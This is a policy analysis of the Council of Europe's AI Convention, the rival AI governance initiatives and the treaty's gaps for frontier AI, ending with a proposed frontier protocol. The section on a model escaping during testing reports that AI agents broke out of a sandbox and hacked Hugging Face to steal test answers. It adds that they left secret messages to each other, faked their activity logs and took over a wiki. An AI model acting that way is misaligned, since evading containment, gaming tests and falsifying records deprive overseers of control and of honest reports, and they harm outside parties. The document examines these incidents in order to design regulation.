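European researchers disagree about how much this matters. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, a collection of views from a Central European institute for Asian studies, one contributor described WAICO as "built to normalize Beijing's alternative to rights-based AI governance" but thought China's bid for leadership was still more aspiration than achievement. Another, Veronika Blablová, suggested it may be a mistake to treat WAICO mainly as a body that sets norms. If she is right, WAICO competes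 with the AI Convention for ministers' time and goodwill but does little to replace the convention's rules.

So far, few of the treaty's most likely recruits have joined WAICO. Of the 31 non-European countries that belong to an older Council of Europe treaty but can't yet join this one, only Brazil, Cameroon, Kazakhstan and Senegal are on SESEC's list of WAICO members. Most of the other members have never joined a Council of Europe treaty, and several, such as Myanmar and Iran, are very unlikely to be invited to join the AI treaty.

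Serbia belongs to the Council of Europe and wants to join the EU, yet it helped found the Chinese organisation WAICO and has not signed the AI Convention. WAICO probably isn't what stopped it from signing, because Serbia had already gone 22 months without doing so when WAICO opened. Georgia signed the AI Convention and later WAICO's agreement, apparently seeing no conflict between them.

### BRICS and the African Union

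BRICS has a common position on AI but no treaty. At their July 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro, BRICS leaders adopted a non-binding statement that the UN should be at the centre of global AI governance. That favours a future UN agreement over a European one, at least in principle.

In practice, BRICS members have made different choices. The group had ten full members at the time, not counting Saudi Arabia, whose status was ambiguous. Seven of them (Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and South Africa) are now in WAICO. India and the United Arab Emirates have instead signed a US-led declaration on AI technology, and Egypt has done neither. A group this divided is unlikely to write a rival treaty soon, though its members may keep saying that the UN should write one.

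The African Union adopted a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. It asks the Union's 55 members to develop skills, infrastructure and national rules, and to seek more influence in global talks, but it creates no legal duties. An African government could carry out the strategy and also join the AI Convention. Joining might even help it carry out the strategy, since both call for national safeguards.

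The African Union is unlikely to turn the strategy into a treaty quickly, given how slowly its cybersecurity convention took effect. African governments have been much faster to join projects set up by others. Thirteen are in WAICO and 14 are parties to the Budapest Convention, but only Cameroon and Senegal are in both. That suggests the Council of Europe could still approach many African governments about joining the AI Convention.

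### China and India have kept quiet about the treaty

China and India do not appear to have taken a public position on the AI Convention, but their conduct elsewhere gives some idea of what they would say.

In a paper for UN talks in July 2026, China wrote that countries should respect each other's "digital sovereignty" and choose their own path in developing technology, The Next Web reports. That principle is hard to reconcile with the AI Convention, whose parties would review each other's reports on courts, elections and human rights. To join, China would also need an invitation from every party. It therefore has little reason to ask for one, and no reason to attack a treaty that isn't yet in force.

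India's position is less clear. It did not join WAICO, according to Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*, and it hosted the first summit in a global AI series to be held in a developing country. It works with the United States on securing supply chains and with China and Russia in BRICS. India seems to want a leading role in several forums without a binding commitment in any of them. That does not rule out the AI Convention, but joining a European treaty late would be an odd choice for a government that can convene its own summit.

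### The United States signed, then changed course

The United States signed the AI Convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, when Joe Biden was president. It has not ratified the treaty, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, revoked Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day, and has opposed international AI rules since.

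President Donald Trump's administration refused to endorse the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. In January 2026 he ordered the United States out of 66 international organisations, including the Venice Commission, a Council of Europe body that advises on constitutional law. On 22 September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

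At home, the policy is voluntary cooperation. Tanner and colleagues report that a June 2026 order lets developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release, and expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

This policy doesn't obviously conflict with the AI Convention, which lets each party choose how to deal with private companies and doesn't require licences. The main obstacle to US membership is political, because the administration objects to international bodies having a say over AI, however mild their rules.

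An unratified signature has very little effect. It obliges the United States only not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and the text is so general that it's hard to think of a policy that clearly would. It also gives the United States no vote in the Conference of the Parties and no veto over new members.

Trump could end even this obligation with a letter. President Bush did so in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, and Trump did it in 2019 with the Arms Trade Treaty. He had not done so with the AI Convention by late October 2026. Since the signature doesn't burden his administration, he may have left it in place through oversight or indifference rather than interest.

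### Could the United States still ratify?

American law offers three routes into an international agreement:

| Route | Who must agree | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators voting | Budapest Convention |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and a majority in both houses | Trade agreement with Canada and Mexico |
| Executive agreement | The president alone, if existing law and powers are enough | Minamata Convention on mercury |

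The first route, Senate approval, is the slowest. President Bush sent the Budapest Convention to the Senate in November 2003, and the Senate took until August 2006, nearly three years, to approve it, even though the treaty was useful to prosecutors and had little organised opposition. An AI treaty would face much more opposition.

An executive agreement would suit the AI Convention best, because parties may "maintain" laws they already have. A future president could argue that American civil rights, consumer and privacy law already meets the treaty's requirements. Critics could fairly reply that the treaty also calls for independent oversight of AI, which no single federal body provides. The treaty's exception for federal states might help with matters that state governments control.

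Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The new Congress meets in January 2027. It can hold hearings, ask the administration for its view of the treaty and pass AI bills, though Trump can veto them.

A Democratic Congress could not ratify the treaty by itself, because all three routes in the table need the president. A Democratic majority would also fall well short of two-thirds of the Senate. Unless Trump changes his mind, the United States will not become a party before a new president takes office in January 2029. The midterms could still matter indirectly, because a federal AI law, if one passed, would make it easier for that president to say that the country already complies.

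### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The United States has its own international AI project, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025. It aims to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals, and its founding declaration is not binding. Pax Silica began with seven countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Ten more partners joined in June 2026, including the EU, Germany, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and Kazakhstan, and the total later reached 25.

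In November the United States tried to turn the group into a wider economic security pact. EU countries objected to vague definitions, wording about superintelligence and possible limits on their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The EU did not sign the resulting San Francisco Declaration, but ten countries did: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The declaration aims to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology, according to Combs' *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026).

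Pax Silica mostly doesn't cover the AI Convention's subject, so a country could join Pax Silica to secure its chip supply and also join the convention to protect welfare claimants. Three of the six negotiating states that haven't signed the convention (Argentina, Australia and Costa Rica) have joined Pax Silica, but that doesn't explain why they haven't signed. Australia, for example, could have signed at any time in the 15 months before the American project began.

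Washington could start asking its partners to choose between AI projects. The Next Web reports that the State Department has drafted a letter to the 35 countries that signed a statement on AI opportunities in June, warning them against "duplicative initiatives". The draft mentions neither China nor WAICO, though WAICO is probably the target, and the department had not sent it when the report appeared. A small country that wants American chips might respond to such a letter by cautiously putting off any new AI commitment, including the Council of Europe's treaty.

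### The EU's push for a global agreement

The EU has ratified the AI Convention, yet its leaders are looking for a wider agreement elsewhere. In September 2026 Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier AI, according to the headline of Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). The same month António Costa, who chairs meetings of EU leaders, told the General Assembly that the UN should play a "central role" in setting global standards, according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026).

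The American midterms encouraged von der Leyen, who now sees a chance to discuss global AI governance with Congress, though she expects it to take time. According to Uuk's summary, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the EU was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN. She did not list the Council of Europe. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that EU leaders discussed AI in depth for the first time in Dublin on 13 November and will return to its governance in February 2027.

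The agreement has no text or list of members yet, and no one has decided whether it would be binding. The timing is also unfavourable. The United States holds the G20 presidency until the end of 2026 and takes over the G7 in 2027, so Trump's officials will run the G7's agenda for most of the period in which the EU hopes to make progress. The G20 is more promising because the United Kingdom takes over its presidency in 2027, and China and India are both members.

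Governments can make a political agreement faster than a treaty, but they also forget it sooner. One warning is the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary system for companies to report how they manage AI risks. Officials updated the system in May 2026, but the leaders' texts from the G7 summit in Évian the next month did not mention it, according to Tanner and colleagues.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

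Canada proposes a new body to examine AI models before companies release them. Prime Minister Mark Carney suggested in September 2026 that it could resemble the Financial Stability Board, and his AI minister, Evan Solomon, has discussed it with G7 and G20 governments (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026).

Canada may have in mind something like the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 after the financial crisis. Finance ministries, central banks and regulators from major economies use the board to agree on standards and review each other's progress. It has no founding treaty and can't force members to comply. A technology board on the same model could start work as soon as enough governments agreed, without waiting for parliaments to ratify a treaty.

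The proposed global tech stability board still has no members. On 3 December, Solomon said that governments needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). He had been more guarded in September, turning to domestic policy when a reporter asked whether Canada was leading the effort.

Canada also joined 19 other countries that month in asking UN members to explore a new international institution, which would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems reach certain levels of capability. The other signatories included Finland, Germany, Ireland, Norway, South Africa and Türkiye. Türkiye has still not signed the AI Convention. South Africa is also a founding member of WAICO, so its government evidently doesn't regard the Chinese organisation as enough.

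Neither the board nor the UN institution would legally conflict with the AI Convention. Both concern a model's capabilities before anyone uses it, while the treaty mainly concerns the effects on people once a model is in use.

### Calls for a treaty on red lines

Some campaigners want governments to ban the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, issued a Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI system or user should cross. Their examples of what to ban included AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and systems that copy themselves without human permission.

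With less than a month left, governments have not reached such an agreement. Two of the organisations behind the call, The Future Society and CeSIA, have signed an open letter asking EU leaders to back Canada's board. They may think a body that tests models is easier to obtain than a list of bans, or that it could be used to enforce such a list later.

The parties to the AI Convention could add a red lines treaty to it as a protocol. But the Convention doesn't cover national defence, so AI in weapons would probably need a separate agreement. Campaigners who want China and the United States in the same treaty have good reason to start at the UN. If they succeeded, the new treaty would compete with the Convention, since most governments would rather explain one AI treaty to their parliament than two.

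### Are the treaty's own supporters investing elsewhere?

At least eight of the AI Convention's 21 signatories have joined or promoted one of these other projects since June 2026. Canada and Norway signed the September statement at the UN, and the EU is seeking a global pact. Israel, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration, and Georgia joined WAICO.

Countries could be drawn away partly because governments' worries have changed. The negotiators in Strasbourg were thinking mainly of discrimination, surveillance and unfair automated decisions. The September statement refers to AI systems that evade safety tests and break into computers. A duty to give people remedies does little to address those dangers. Ministers who want to respond quickly are also unlikely to choose a treaty that has received one ratification in two years.

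The choice of partners also matters, because an agreement on frontier models without the United States and China would leave out the two countries with about 90% of the largest machines. The G20 and the UN include both. The United States has signed the AI Convention, but the administration ignores the signature, and there is no realistic prospect that China will sign.

The treaty's supporters can pursue rival projects without abandoning it. The EU completed its ratification this year, and Canada has reported work on its own. But preparing a treaty for parliament takes officials' time, and in most countries the same few people handle every AI negotiation. If Canada's board takes shape in 2027 while its ratification is delayed again, that would be fairly strong evidence that Canada gives the board priority.

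### The complaint that Africa and Asia were left out

No African state helped write the AI Convention, and the only Asian states that did were Japan and Israel. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* argues that Western governments and companies dominate AI rule-making and often sideline the priorities of other countries. *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), from the South Centre, a research organisation that developing countries set up in Geneva, makes a similar complaint about the many recent AI summits. At WAICO's launch, Guterres said, "Every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

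The Council of Europe's answer to rival projects is mostly in the treaty and its explanatory report. The treaty builds on human rights that its drafters considered universal, and states that took no part in the talks can ask to join later.

The first part of the answer is reasonable, because a Kenyan whose benefit claim a computer has wrongly refused needs an explanation and an appeal as much as a Norwegian does, and Kenya accepted the UN covenants decades ago. The second part is weaker, because a right to ask for an invitation is much less than a say in drafting the treaty, and any party can refuse the request. Compared with WAICO's open membership, the procedure looks like one in which Europeans judge who is fit to join.

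WAICO's claim to be inclusive also deserves some scepticism. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and pays for the training. Twenty-eight other governments signed the agreement within a year of the proposal, so they had limited time to reshape it. SESEC questions whether WAICO's openness will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese standards.

The complaint may matter more for AI than it did for cybercrime, because it is partly about what the treaty covers and not only about who wrote it. Many developing countries want computing power, skills and investment before they want rules on systems they have yet to buy. Letting Kenya or India help draft the first protocol would address the complaint about who writes the rules, but a protocol on access to AI, or money for training, would do more to address the complaint about what they cover.

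### Which states could each project attract?

Governments don't divide neatly into camps. Kazakhstan, for example, belongs to WAICO, Pax Silica and the Budapest Convention. Bennett School (2026), a Cambridge University study of 327 official policy documents, argues that describing AI diplomacy as a race between the United States, China and the EU is misleading.

No rule prevents a state from joining both the AI Convention and several of the projects below, but pressure from Washington or Beijing, or a shortage of staff, might still stop it.

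| Project | Form and status | States it could attract | Effect on the AI Convention | Can a state join both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | UN bodies without power to make rules; next session May 2027 | All UN members already take part | Complements it, but gives governments a reason to wait | Yes |
| WAICO | Intergovernmental organisation with 38 members | Developing countries that want training and technology, such as Kenya and Senegal | Competes for attention and goodwill | Yes, as Georgia has |
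| BRICS statement | Non-binding, adopted in 2025 | BRICS members and partners | Favours the UN over a European treaty | Yes |
| African Union strategy | Non-binding plan, adopted in 2024 | All 55 African Union members | Complements it | Yes |
| Pax Silica | Non-binding declarations; widened in November 2026 | US partners and countries in the chip trade, such as India and Australia | Mostly ignores it | Yes, unless Washington asks partners to choose |
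| EU's global agreement | No text yet | G7 and G20 members first | Competes for its supporters' time | Probably |
| Technology Stability Board | Canadian proposal without members | G7 and G20 countries | Covers a different subject, but competes for time | Probably |
| Red lines treaty | Campaign without a draft treaty | Governments worried about extreme risks | Could become a protocol or a rival | Probably |

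## What would wider membership change for the oversight of frontier AI?

Wider membership would change little unless the new members also agreed on stricter rules. The AI Convention lets each party decide how to control private companies, leaves out most research on unreleased systems, and doesn't require developers to report incidents. Most developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) are based in the United States and China, and neither country is likely to join soon. Wider membership could still help governments warn each other about dangerous models, and would give a later protocol more potential members.

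### Different rules for public bodies and companies

Under Article 3, public authorities must follow the whole treaty, and so must private companies acting on their behalf. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, this includes companies working under government contracts, so the treaty would cover a developer's work on a benefits chatbot for a ministry.

A looser rule applies to the rest of a developer's business. Each party must "address risks and impacts" from private companies, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". The second option requires no new law, and the measures can be voluntary, according to the explanatory report. A future American president could therefore cite the June 2026 order that lets developers show their models to the government before release as such a measure.

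Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it later. The Dutch Treaty Database listed three declarations in October 2026:

| Signatory | Choice | What it means for companies |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Apply the treaty's principles and obligations | The same general duties that Norway applies to public bodies |
| Ukraine | Take "other appropriate measures" | Unclear, because the declaration doesn't name any measures |
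| EU | Apply the principles and obligations through the AI Act | The AI Act and other relevant EU law |

Norway's declaration is the broadest, but Norway has no frontier developer. The EU's declaration covers companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU, which doesn't clearly include a company still testing a model in its own laboratory. The European Commission also proposed to carry out the treaty "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law, as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025) shows. Ratification therefore gave EU regulators no new powers over developers.

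The other 18 signatories have yet to declare a choice. They include the two whose declarations matter most, the United States and the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters.

### Was the compromise on companies worth it?

When the treaty opened for signature in September 2024, Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who had taken part in the talks, told Reuters that its lighter scrutiny of companies was a disappointing double standard. Her objection is especially strong for frontier AI, because private companies build nearly all of the most capable models. Binding a public body such as a welfare office more tightly than a developer such as OpenAI makes little sense for addressing the gravest risks.

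Defenders of the compromise can reply that a stricter rule might have driven some governments away. According to press reports during the talks, the United States wanted each government to be free to leave private companies out. The final text is firmer, because every party must do something about them. The drafters also expected governments that choose other measures to develop their approach over time.

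But the treaty sets no deadline for them to do so. The negotiators weakened the rule for everyone, partly to include the United States, which has not ratified the treaty.

### Defence, security and research

National defence is outside the treaty altogether, so its rules don't apply to a model that an army uses to choose targets.

The treaty's exception for national security is partial, since security work must still respect human rights law. If a developer supplies the same model to an intelligence agency and a hospital, the treaty still covers the hospital's use. It also covers ordinary police work, unless national security is at stake.

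This exception could matter a good deal for frontier AI. Developers test whether their models can attack computer networks or help someone make a weapon, and a government could easily describe such tests as security work.

Research is the most important exclusion for frontier developers. The treaty doesn't apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If the developer later releases the system, its design and development should also comply, according to the explanatory report.

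A developer therefore has some reason to follow the rules while building a product it means to sell. But it may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. The treaty doesn't define "made available", so it is unclear whether a model would count if only the developer's own staff use it.

### Which articles could reach a developer?

If a party makes the same choice as Norway and a developer releases a new model there, the most useful article would probably be Article 16, whose duties on risk management and testing would apply to the model. According to the explanatory report, testing may involve giving independent auditors access to parts of the system.

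A government could base a demanding safety law on that article, but it could also do much less, because the treaty doesn't specify what governments should test for or how much risk is too much. Under the article, governments must also consider a system's "intended use", which is awkward for a general-purpose model that can write poems, diagnose illnesses and find security flaws.

Article 16 also includes a duty to consider bans, which could lead a government to outlaw the use of models to manipulate voters, for example. But the duty refers to uses of AI, and doesn't mention models that may be too dangerous to build.

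Article 12 requires parties to take measures "as appropriate" to promote the reliability of AI systems. These measures "could include" requirements on quality and security. The explanatory report calls for systems to be "secure and safe by design" and recommends technical standards and ways to check that developers follow them. But a government could satisfy the article by doing little more than supporting an industry standard.

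The explanatory report comes closest to addressing loss of control over a model in its comments on Article 15. They recommend, where appropriate, constraints that a system cannot override and human supervisors with the training and authority to intervene. However, they concern systems that make or influence decisions about people's rights, and the report isn't binding.

The rules on supervision would work slowly. Article 26 requires independent oversight bodies, but they check compliance with the treaty only "as given effect" in their own country. If a government relies on voluntary promises, its oversight body may have little else to check. The explanatory report also allows this body to sit within a government department, as long as it is independent enough to do its work.

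Under Article 24, a country has two years after joining to file its first report. A country that joined on 1 July 2027 could therefore wait until mid-2029 to describe how it controls developers. By then, the developers would probably have replaced the models the country had in mind when it joined.

### A model that escapes during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and hacked another company. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes what was known that month. OpenAI was measuring how well AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. Researchers had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks and placed the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access.

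The agents exploited an unknown software flaw to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. Nobody appears to have told them to do so.

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI disclosed its role. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. According to KQED, it was still unclear in July whether the agents had taken customers' data.

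Another OpenAI incident shows how easily such problems can cross borders. In spring 2026, the company's agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, some of them messages to each other. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

Suppose a similar escape happens after the AI Convention enters into force, and AI agents being tested in an American laboratory break into a clinic's computers in Tarvia and copy its patients' records.

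If the United States is a party, it could argue that the treaty doesn't apply because the developer was testing an unreleased model. That argument depends on whether the test falls under the exception for tests that could interfere with human rights. Copying medical records clearly interferes with privacy, but the developer could say it used a sandbox to prevent any outside effect.

That defence has weakened since July 2026. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's disclosure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It is now hard to argue that testing a model's hacking skills with its filters off has no potential to harm outsiders.

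If the treaty did apply, its effect would depend largely on the American declaration. If the United States made the same choice as Norway, it would need measures to manage the risk and hold the developer accountable, whereas a voluntary code might be enough if it followed Ukraine. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI voluntarily paused part of its internal work on a later model, Astra, until it had stronger security.

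Even with Norway's choice, the escape alone wouldn't prove that the United States had broken the treaty, because the treaty requires governments to have suitable measures and an accident can happen despite them. American courts might already provide some of the accountability the treaty requires. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack alleges OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do. OpenAI says the case has no merit.

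The United States should also share what it knows with Tarvia. The information exchange under Article 25 applies even where the research exclusion does, so it is perhaps the most useful part of the treaty for frontier AI. But parties only have to exchange information "as appropriate", with no deadline. The treaty also doesn't require the developer to tell its own government, so officials in Washington may never receive a warning to pass on.

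**If Tarvia is a party**, it can ask the United States for information, raise the case at the Conference of the Parties and seek negotiations. The treaty gives it no right to compensation, and it cannot inspect the laboratory or stop the tests. Tarvia must also look after its own patients and may owe them a remedy, though its courts could find it hard to enforce a judgment against a company with no business there.

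The Budapest Convention might help Tarvia more. If Tarvia and the United States both belong to it, Tarvian police could ask US authorities to preserve the developer's logs and hand them over. Prosecution would still be difficult, because there may be no person who intended the break-in.

The duty to share information applies only if both countries are parties to the treaty. If the United States had signed the treaty but not ratified it, the American government would have no duty to warn Tarvia. If Tarvia had not joined, the parties could warn it but would not have to.

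### What EU and American law already require

Unlike the AI Convention, the EU's AI Act and two American state laws place duties directly on developers. The dates and deadlines for the American laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026):

| | AI Convention | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Not in force | Enforceable against frontier developers since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
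| Managing risk | Each party chooses its measures | Developers must assess and reduce risks | Developers must publish a safety framework | Developers must publish a safety framework |
| Reporting incidents | No duty on developers | Serious incidents, "without undue delay" | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million for a first violation |

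These laws are much more specific than the treaty, but they may not cover an escape during testing either. Arnold and Llerena found that California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident the same way. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and the developer wasn't testing for that behaviour. They doubted that the Hugging Face attack met every condition.

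California's legislators had earlier limited some of SB 53's categories to incidents that cause harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have covered the attack. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants California to strengthen SB 53.

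SB 53 gives California some information about unreleased models. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must assess the risk of catastrophe from using their models internally and send the state a summary of any assessment, normally every three months. But the summaries are confidential, so a government such as Tarvia's would not ordinarily see them.

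Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that some argue the Act's research exemption excludes it. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One difficulty is that the reporting duty begins once a model is on the market, and OpenAI never released the model chiefly responsible for the attack.

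OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, and later reported the takeover of the German wiki. The European Commission would not say when it received the second report. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI had sent no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv noted that the AI Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it.

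The EU can at least demand information from AI developers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Uuk reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected. The AI Convention gives Tarvia no power to put those questions to an American company.

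### Do many members with weak duties help?

If the AI Convention grew to 80 parties without the United States and China, the two countries with about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers would have no duties under it. Most of the 80 would have no frontier developer to regulate, and some would rely on voluntary measures. Membership could even do some harm if ministers cited it as proof that they had dealt with the dangers of frontier AI.

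The treaty gives many countries shared definitions, but these are a fairly weak argument for its value in overseeing frontier AI. It defines an AI system broadly enough to cover both a modern spam filter and OpenAI's latest model. It doesn't define "frontier model", "serious incident" or "loss of control", which regulators would need.

The case for the treaty as a forum is stronger, because eighty governments would probably notice more warning signs than five. A country doesn't need its own AI industry to suffer an attack or to notice one. Hugging Face detected the July break-in itself, and researchers outside OpenAI found the agents on the German wiki.

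Governments can already arrange to share some of this information. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act allows the EU to exchange confidential information with other countries under separate agreements. But 20 governments would need 190 such agreements for every pair to share information, while a single treaty could cover them all.

The AI Convention isn't ready to help its parties share information about frontier AI. It has no rules for keeping shared information confidential, and no equivalent of the Budapest Convention's round-the-clock contact points. The parties could set up a contact network without amending the treaty, and this would be an easy way to make wider membership useful.

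Wide sharing also has risks, because a report on an escape might describe an unpatched software flaw that some governments could use to attack others. The parties could send every member a basic warning and give the technical details only to those that need them to protect their systems.

The best argument for wider membership is that it would provide a base for later protocols. Governments would already have a meeting place, a secretariat and some experience of each other's laws. A smaller group could then adopt strict rules in a protocol without waiting for everyone. But the Budapest Convention's Second Protocol is still not in force more than four years after it opened for signature, and a larger group of negotiators might agree only on a weaker text.

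On balance, the critics are right about what the treaty would do now. More members would make incidents easier to detect but would do little to prevent them unless the countries where the developers are based accepted stronger duties.

### What a frontier protocol would need to contain

Arnold and Llerena's proposals for American law offer a good starting point for a protocol, although they were not writing about the AI Convention. Combined with the gaps in the treaty, they suggest six main elements:

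1. **Unreleased models.** The protocol should cover any sufficiently capable model from the time its developer starts using it internally. Otherwise the research exclusion would remove many of the most important cases.
2. **Safe testing.** Developers should have to secure the sandbox before they test dangerous abilities with the usual filters off. The EU's first requests for information already ask whether models run in environments they can't break out of, as Constantin reported.
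3. **Early incident reports.** Developers should report a loss of control or the theft of a model even if nobody has been hurt. They could send a short notice first and a fuller account once they have contained the problem.
4. **Warnings across borders.** The host government should have to warn affected countries within a fixed time, under common rules on confidentiality.
5. **Power to check.** Regulators need to be able to demand documents and send in independent auditors. In November 2026, campaigners and researchers complained to EU leaders that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, according to Uuk.
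6. **A narrow security exception.** A government might keep the details of a military test secret, but it should still have to warn another country that a model had broken into its networks.

The fuller account in the third element should include details missing from OpenAI's first disclosure, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had, and how long the company took to notice and stop them. Without those details, another government can't tell whether the incident reflects a careless test or a new level of danger.

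Badly designed rules could discourage the testing that reveals these dangers. If a company had to report only what its risk assessments found, it could avoid reporting by doing fewer assessments. Arnold and Llerena therefore recommend minimum requirements for assessments. They also favour regular reports, which would reduce the pressure to rush an assessment just before a release.

### Who would have to join?

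The United States matters most, because it hosts OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It is very unlikely to ratify the AI Convention before 2029, let alone a stricter protocol. Canada's proposed board for examining models could start sooner, since it needs no treaty.

China would be the next most important member. It already accepts the principle of incident reporting. In July 2025, only China and the EU required such reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). China would be harder to persuade to join a treaty on democracy and human rights. If, as is usual, the protocol admitted only parties to the main treaty, China would first need an invitation to join that treaty, which any existing party could block. A separate agreement on testing and incidents would suit China better.

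The protocol's rule on entry into force could require ratification by countries with a certain share of the world's largest AI computers, instead of simply a number of ratifications. On the UN panel's estimates, a 50% threshold would require the United States, which has about 75%, and a 90% threshold would require China as well. Such a rule would keep the protocol from taking effect without the countries that have most of these computers, but it would also let one or two governments delay it for everyone else.

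A group without either country could instead set conditions on access to its markets. The EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada could require any company that sells AI models there to report incidents involving all its models, including those it never releases. This would apply to American developers that sell in those markets, and it would cover incidents that are missed when the duty to report begins only once a particular model is on the market.

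Washington might retaliate with tariffs or other pressure, and a developer could decide to leave a small market. Leaving many markets at once would be much harder, so wider membership would strengthen a protocol of this kind. Brazil or India would strengthen it more than a dozen small states would, because developers would lose far more customers by leaving.
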